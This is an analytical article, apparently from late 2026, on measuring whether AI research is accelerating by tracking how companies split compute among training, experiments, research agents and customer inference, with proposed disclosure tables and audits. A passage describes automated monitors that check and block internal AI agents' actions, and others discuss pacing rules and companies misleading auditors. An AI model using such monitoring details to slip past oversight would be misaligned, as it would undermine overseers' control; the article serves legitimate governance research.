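Cunningham and colleagues explain how a burst could end. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient would reduce the total compute to 55 percent, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it infinitely efficient would only halve the total. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Software that already achieves half of a chip's peak speed can get at most twice as fast. Two of these researchers list several reasons why an acceleration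 might fade in a research note published by METR (2026), but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A test has to use a company's own compute rather than the world's chip supply, because a company can grow its compute faster than that supply by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 20 to 30 percent for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together that year. Flat compute is hard to find, since the leading companies' compute has been growing several-fold a year.

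The next best test is to compare growth rates. Suppose a company's compute has been tripling every year, and so has its algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of capability needs a third as much training compute each year. If efficiency began growing tenfold a year while compute still tripled, more compute would be a poor explanation for the change.

The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to threefold a year for pretraining alone, and from 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Estimates from different methods differ by as much as the change that would signal a takeoff, so only a change measured with the same method throughout would count. Efficiency can also improve without raising the best achievable result. In an example from Chan and colleagues, scoring 50 percent on a benchmark takes fewer and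 fewer resources while the highest score stays at 75 percent. A takeoff should also bring faster gains in the best models.

### Published forecasts

Dean's forecast is unusually detailed about how a leading company would divide its compute during a takeoff. The columns below leave out monitoring, which takes 2 to 4 percent:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
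| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Data generation | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customer inference | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| AI researchers' share of the compute for them and experiments | 20% | 40% | 30% | 15% |

The values in the last row, which are calculated from two of the other rows, rise and then fall. The formula predicts this pattern when σ is below 1, yet here it comes from a scenario that ends 2027 with superintelligent AI researchers. Dean keeps their share of compute at 6 percent because a higher share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments.

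The two are consistent because research labour can grow enormously while its share falls. In the forecast, the company's total compute grows almost fourfold between 2026 and late 2027, so the chips that run AI researchers increase about sixfold, and each chip runs a far better researcher. The fall from 40 to 15 percent would imply a σ of about 0.7 if *h* rose a hundredfold over that period, and about 0.9 if it rose a millionfold. A σ slightly below 1 still allows a very large speed-up, so a falling share would not rule out a takeoff.

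Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and its starting point looks doubtful. Training runs take 62 percent of development compute in the 2024 column, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth that year. Either many of Dean's training runs are what other analysts call experiments, or the figure is wrong. How the runs are classified changes the result considerably. If half of the training compute in each column were really for experiments, AI researchers' share would fall only from 13 percent in 2026 to 12 percent in late 2027, which is close to what the formula gives for a σ of 1.

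A commenter on the LessWrong post about indicators reached a similar ratio by different reasoning. The commenter guessed that once AI systems made OpenAI's researchers at least as productive as if they worked ten times faster, the company would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference. Inference would then take at most 17 percent of the combined spending, close to Dean's 15 percent for late 2027. As an illustration, the commenter gave each researcher 2,000 chips for experiments at $2 an hour each, or $35 million a year. At five to one, inference would cost up to $7 million a year per researcher. The commenter thought the ratio could be much higher if the AI systems didn't need to think for long. These are informal guesses, and their agreement adds little evidence because people who discuss the same scenarios often share assumptions.

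The post gives no split. Its fast scenario relies on ever-increasing training budgets and better chips as well as better algorithms, and the post lists rapid growth in data-centre spending as a sign that the scenario is coming true. That growth would support a forecast of fast AI progress, but not of a takeoff driven by software alone.

### Signals and predictions

| Signal | Those who expect a software-driven takeoff | Sceptics | How well it separates them |
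|---|---|---|---|
| First rise in compute for running AI researchers | Rises from near zero | Rises from near zero | Not at all |
| AI researchers' share, relative to experiments, once AI does most of the research | Keeps rising if σ is above 1; may fall if σ is slightly below 1 | Levels off or falls | A continued rise is strong evidence for easy substitution; a fall is weak evidence against a takeoff |
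| Development against customer inference | Development gains, mainly to run AI researchers | Development may gain, mainly for experiments | Poorly, unless the company divides development further |
| Final runs against experiments | Final runs stop growing while models keep improving | Final runs have to keep growing | Fairly well, using the size of runs over several generations |
| Small experiments against large ones | Compute moves to small experiments, and their results hold at full size | Compute stays in large runs, and promising ideas wait for them | Well, but no company publishes the figures |
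| Progress on flat compute | Speeds up and continues to do so | Slows, perhaps after a brief burst | Best of all, but no leading company has flat compute |

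## Checking a shift against other causes

A company's compute split can also change for reasons unrelated to how well AI researchers can replace experiments. Many of these causes can be identified by signs such as a sudden start on a known date, or a rise in one category that matches a fall in another. Even if a shift shows none of these signs, it is evidence of a takeoff only if it leads to faster progress.

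### Inference that isn't research labour

Reinforcement learning is probably the easiest thing to mistake for a growing AI workforce, because so much of it is inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited reports of how they use compute. It counts the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with coding agents and evaluations. Suppose agents take 5 percent of a company's development compute and reinforcement learning takes 10 percent, four-fifths of it for generating attempts. Internal inference is then 13 percent. If reinforcement learning triples while the agents stay at 5 percent, internal inference rises to 29 percent, although the agents have done no extra work.

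The logs that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep would distinguish inference for reinforcement learning from inference by agents working for researchers. For each piece of internal inference, a company would record whether the output feeds into training and which research jobs the model launched. Attempts made during reinforcement learning feed into training, while an agent working for a researcher mostly writes code and launches jobs. Without logs, the best clue is timing, because reinforcement learning for a new model should peak before the release, whereas researchers use agents all year.

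Monitoring AI agents also adds inference. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action by an agent on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August the monitors blocked more than 20,000 decisions, about one in 47,000, so they must have checked more than 900 million. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the flagging rate as one or two per thousand, so this system must check 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If the monitors are language models, that takes a lot of inference. A company that went from checking a sample of its agents' actions to checking all of them would report more internal inference without getting any more research done.

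Some agent use is wasteful, because staff who don't pay for tokens have little reason to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. This waste makes research labour look easier to substitute for experiments than it is. Suppose the labour from each chip rises tenfold and the ratio of agents' compute to experiments' compute doubles. The formula for σ then gives 1.3. But if half of the agents' compute was wasted in the second period and none in the first, the ratio of useful agent compute to experiment compute hasn't changed, and σ is 1.

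If agents are wasting tokens, agent use should grow much faster than the number of experiments agents launch. The waste should also shrink quickly if the company gives each team a token budget. OpenAI's record number of experiments per experimenter in August suggests that some of its growth in agent use was useful, though additional chips may explain part of the record.

### Customers, chip deliveries and accounts

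When weak demand frees chips for development, a company would probably use them for both agents and experiments, so the ratio between those two should change less than development's overall share of compute. A company with spare chips also has no reason to rent more at a premium.

Weak demand is a poor explanation for Anthropic's shift towards development in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the first quarter at an annualised 81-fold, or about threefold in three months. More efficient serving is a more plausible explanation, because it frees chips even while demand is growing. It would show up as more tokens served per chip-hour.

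Companies also add chips in large batches. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so one new site can make up a large part of a company's total. Suppose a company divides 100,000 chips evenly between customers and development, then opens a site with 50,000 more and uses all of them for a training run. Development's share jumps from 50 to 67 percent, then falls back as customers fill the new capacity. The shift starts when the site opens, so its timing reflects an order placed a year or more earlier. New chips can also sit unused for a while, and they will inflate some other category unless the company reports idle chips separately.

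A change in accounting can move costs between categories without any change in how chips are used. One category rises by as much as another falls, and the total stays the same. The company could settle the question by restating earlier periods under the new categories. The effect can be large. OpenAI's inference for free users cost billions of dollars and may have been counted under sales and marketing.

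Rules that limit research compute would give companies a motive to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to avoid it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. That makes sense for enforcing a limit, but figures compiled this way would overstate how much compute goes into improving models.

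### Pauses and deliberate shifts

OpenAI's August restrictions moved chips between groups of models within a week, and future safety measures could move far more chips. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate to slow development. IFP, a think tank, proposes that when automated research crosses a risk threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources to inference and new applications or to making research safer. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that paces itself cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and raises customer inference from 19 to 51 percent.

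The company cut research because it was too effective, but anyone who saw only those percentages might conclude that research had become less valuable. Announced dates help identify such cases, though they may be hard to follow. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a conditional rule could bind one company and not another, or apply one week and not the next.

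A pause might look like a good natural experiment, since it removes compute while the researchers stay. It would be a weak test of σ, however. Dean and Larsen's example cuts research compute to 30 percent of its former level. If people still did nearly all the research, the production function with equal weights would predict these results:

| σ | Research effort after the cut |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% of the former level |
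| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 60% |

These differences are much too small to detect with current measures of progress. For a hundredfold increase in labour, the same formula gives a gap between 2-fold and 30-fold, which is large enough to detect. The effect of taking compute away from researchers is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if researchers became abundant.

### Does progress speed up too?

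If AI systems contribute a lot to research, a company should make faster progress for each unit of compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. A precise figure might require training extra models that the company would never sell, but estimates from existing runs would still be informative. The measure doesn't show what caused an improvement. Some designs save more compute in larger runs, so a company that has only trained a bigger model can seem to have found better algorithms.

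No leading company publishes such a series. Outsiders mostly rely on benchmarks, and in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* the company argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. The most useful release since October is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen:

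log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. The right-hand column converts each value into a typical probability, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
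| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Most of the recent improvement came in 2026. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This is a clear acceleration in one important part of AI development, and it came in the year that many of OpenAI's researchers began using agents.

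OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI has promoted its agents heavily, so its modest estimate of their role deserves some weight.

Log-perplexity measures progress without accounting for the compute used to achieve it. According to thezvi, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexity scores. If OpenAI also published how much compute it used to pretrain each model, the ratio of the two figures would show how much more efficient its pretraining became between them. This ratio is almost exactly the measure that Chan and colleagues propose.

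The scores have other weaknesses. They leave out everything after pretraining, including the training that taught models to reason step by step, which brought much of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the scores may not fully correct for this. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and if its models wrote some of that code, newer models may predict it better for reasons unrelated to general ability.

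The figures are becoming comparable between companies. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokeniser, and reported a figure of 0.819, which it considers close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies with different tokenisers would need another unit, such as the number of bits needed to predict each byte of text.

Pachocki thinks a sudden burst of advances in pretraining, like the one OpenAI saw in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027. Mathematicians can check a proof without a large cluster, but a new pretraining method has to succeed in an experiment. Pachocki accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but replies that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain and small tests can confirm them, abundant AI researchers could speed up progress even with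 few extra chips.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a more general test. According to Chan and colleagues, it defines a threshold for automated research as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In the latest public result, a November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it may meet this definition imminently, which implies that it hadn't yet met it.

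If AI research labour alone caused a sustained doubling in the speed of progress, that would be evidence about σ. If σ is 1 and compute is unchanged, doubling research effort in the production function takes 4 times the labour with equal weights, or 10 times with a compute weight of 0.7. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. But Anthropic's spending on compute nearly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so progress could have doubled in speed with much less help from AI. Anthropic would need to show how it separated the effect of AI labour from the effect of additional compute.

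Todd reports that when Anthropic's researchers estimated their own productivity gain from the Mythos model, the geometric mean of their answers was fourfold. Anthropic estimates that even a gain of that size would less than double the overall rate of progress. Todd suspects the researchers overestimate the gain, as software engineers did in an earlier METR study. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the researchers' labour productivity rose about 1.6-fold. Todd reckons this would speed up progress about 1.2-fold.

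If σ is 1 and the compute weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, a 1.6-fold gain in labour raises research effort 1.15- to 1.26-fold, and a fourfold gain raises it 1.5- to 2-fold. Both estimates are therefore about what the production function predicts when σ is 1. But anyone who converts a gain in labour into a gain in progress has to assume how much compute matters, so the estimates aren't independent evidence that σ is 1.

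On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, but a chart by Ramez Naam, which converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, puts it on the existing trend. A commenter on Todd's article notes that both start from the same data, so Naam's chart isn't a second measurement. Todd thinks the most likely explanations for a jump are chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large.

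Cunningham and colleagues estimate a productivity gain of 9 percent per index point, which also falls short of a takeoff because a self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 percent. Anthropic could pass its twofold test without reaching that threshold, since progress can double in speed once and then stay at the new rate.

Output measures are most useful alongside the compute split. If the compute used by agents grows relative to experiments but efficiency improves no faster than before, waste or mislabelled reinforcement learning becomes a likely explanation. If efficiency improves much faster while the agents' share falls, σ may be slightly below 1 and a takeoff could still be under way. The comparison has to allow for a delay, since an agent's work this quarter may not reach a released model for another two or three quarters. Chan and colleagues warn that waiting for output measures in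 general may leave less time to respond.

### What compute prices can add

Todd suggests watching the rental price of chips. As AI workers improve, each chip can do more valuable work, so companies should bid up its price until it approaches the value of the extra work. He estimates that an H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's abilities. If each were as useful as an American office worker paid $50 an hour, the chip would do $500 worth of work an hour, 250 times its rent.

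Rental prices had been falling by around 30 percent a year, but Todd found that they rose 30 percent in the four months before he wrote, soon after the announcement of Mythos. If the old trend had continued, they would have fallen about 11 percent, so they ended up roughly 46 percent above that trend.

Rising compute prices are better evidence that AI has become useful than that AI research is accelerating. Customer demand for coding agents would also raise prices, as Todd acknowledges, and so would a shortage of new data centres. The $5 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought at a premium in the third quarter is consistent with all of these explanations. A price rise would be stronger evidence of a takeoff if customer demand were flat, because research would then be the most likely source of the extra demand.

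### Two measures companies could report

Two of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose directly concern how companies divide their compute. One is the distribution of compute, in FLOP, among pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customer use. Companies probably track most of this already for budgeting and planning, but they would still have to sort jobs by purpose. Chan and colleagues think software could do this by tagging each job on a cluster and each agent's log.

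Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. The measure can also mislead, because even without any automation, more efficient models, market conditions or pressure from investors can change how a company divides its compute.

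The other measure is compute's share of research spending:

capital share = development compute costs ÷ total research and development spending

The total includes staff and other costs. Companies already collect these figures for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions would help make them comparable. Chan and colleagues consider this measure only moderately sensitive because it reveals little about a company's techniques.

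The capital share alone is weak evidence of how much research AI systems are doing. Suppose a company spends $70 million on development compute and $30 million on staff, giving a capital share of 70 percent. Spending another $30 million on compute raises the share to 77 percent, whether the money pays for agents or for a larger training run. If chip prices rise 30 percent instead, the share reaches 75 percent with no extra chips. The share could even fall as automation spreads, because people who direct AI systems may become more valuable and earn more. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute.

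To protect commercial secrets, they suggest that companies report both measures to governments in confidence, perhaps for release as industry totals. Totals would hide important differences between companies. The development shares of OpenAI and Anthropic have recently moved in opposite directions, so a combined figure could show no change. Publishing each company's percentages a quarter late would reveal more about the split while keeping chip counts private.

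### What Anthropic's safety figures show

Anthropic has already sorted some of its compute by purpose. Its July figures put safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, at 6 percent of all research compute and 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. The figures cover one week and rely on Anthropic's own classifications, but they show that a company can separate research by aim and by whether AI leads it, which is harder than separating agents from experiments.

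The two percentages also imply safety's share of the remaining research compute. If AI-driven work used a quarter of all research compute, 4 percent of the rest went to safety. If it used a tenth, about 5 percent of the rest did. Safety's share was therefore at least twice as large in AI-driven research as in other research. This need not mean that agents favour safety. Infobae reports that Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs, and those runs may mostly fall outside AI-driven research.

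Such categories blur easily in press coverage. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6 to 12 percent as computing resources for "safety monitoring". Research on how models work and routine checks of agents' actions are different activities and would grow for different reasons, so a published table would need to define each line.

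### Laws, pledges and audits

No law that Chan and colleagues describe requires companies to publish how they split their compute. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of pretraining compute for the systems it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a company could comply without giving any figure for its agents' compute. Securities law has produced more disclosure. Anthropic's filing gives total compute costs and the headings they fall under, but it doesn't separate spending on agents from spending on experiments. Toner and colleagues found that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

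AI companies have made some pledges about reporting and standards, but none of the following commits a company to publishing how it divides compute between agents and experiments. Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly and to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems, partly so that they can monitor such figures. Microsoft has promised to keep reporting its pretraining progress on a common test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that AI companies agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that a discussion of perplexity could help.

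Securities law can also discourage disclosure. thezvi notes that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December 2026 after selling shares to the public, and that publishing new figures could lead people to ask why its prospectus left them out.

Any published split also needs checking. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might understate how far they have automated research for fear of government intervention. Lifland says an auditor would need to confirm how the company uses the compute the auditor can see, and that the company has no other compute. Suppliers' bills would help with the second task, and Anthropic's leaked Amazon bills were consistent with its later filing. But a company could also do research with another company's model, and the model's supplier would record that use as customer inference.

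Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the method could detect a large shift of compute from serving customers to development, but it would be far too imprecise to track agents that use about 1 percent of development compute, as OpenAI's probably did in August.

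### A minimal quarterly table

Dean and Larsen's public report would combine training, experiments and research agents under capabilities research, which takes 64 percent of compute in their example. The combined figure is enough to enforce a limit on research, but it can't help settle the takeoff dispute, which depends on how compute is divided within that category. The company's logs would show that division because they would link each agent to the jobs it launched.

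The smallest table that could separate a takeoff from its main rivals would have about eight lines:

| Line | Unit | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, including their reinforcement learning | Chip-hours | Whether models improve without larger runs |
| Experiments, including trial runs of reinforcement learning | Chip-hours | How much testing accompanies each hour of AI research labour |
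| Agents doing research and development | Chip-hours | The amount of compute that buys research labour |
| Data generation, monitoring and other internal use | Chip-hours | Growth in inference that isn't research labour |
| Customer inference | Chip-hours | Whether demand is pushing chips into or out of development |
| Idle chips and chips rented to others | Chip-hours | Deliveries, outages and weak demand |
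| Development compute and research staff | Dollars | The capital share |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | FLOP | Whether progress per unit of compute is speeding up |

A company could convert its different chips into H100-equivalents and publish the first six lines as percentages. It should also publish the conversion rates, since changing them could change the percentages even if the chips were doing the same work. The last line could be an index that starts at 100, which would show the trend without revealing the size of any training run.

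Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. That interval suits enforcing a limit, but short bursts of reinforcement learning and brief pauses would make each report hard to interpret. Quarterly figures would smooth out many of these, and a note giving the dates of new sites, pauses and changes in definitions would help explain the rest.
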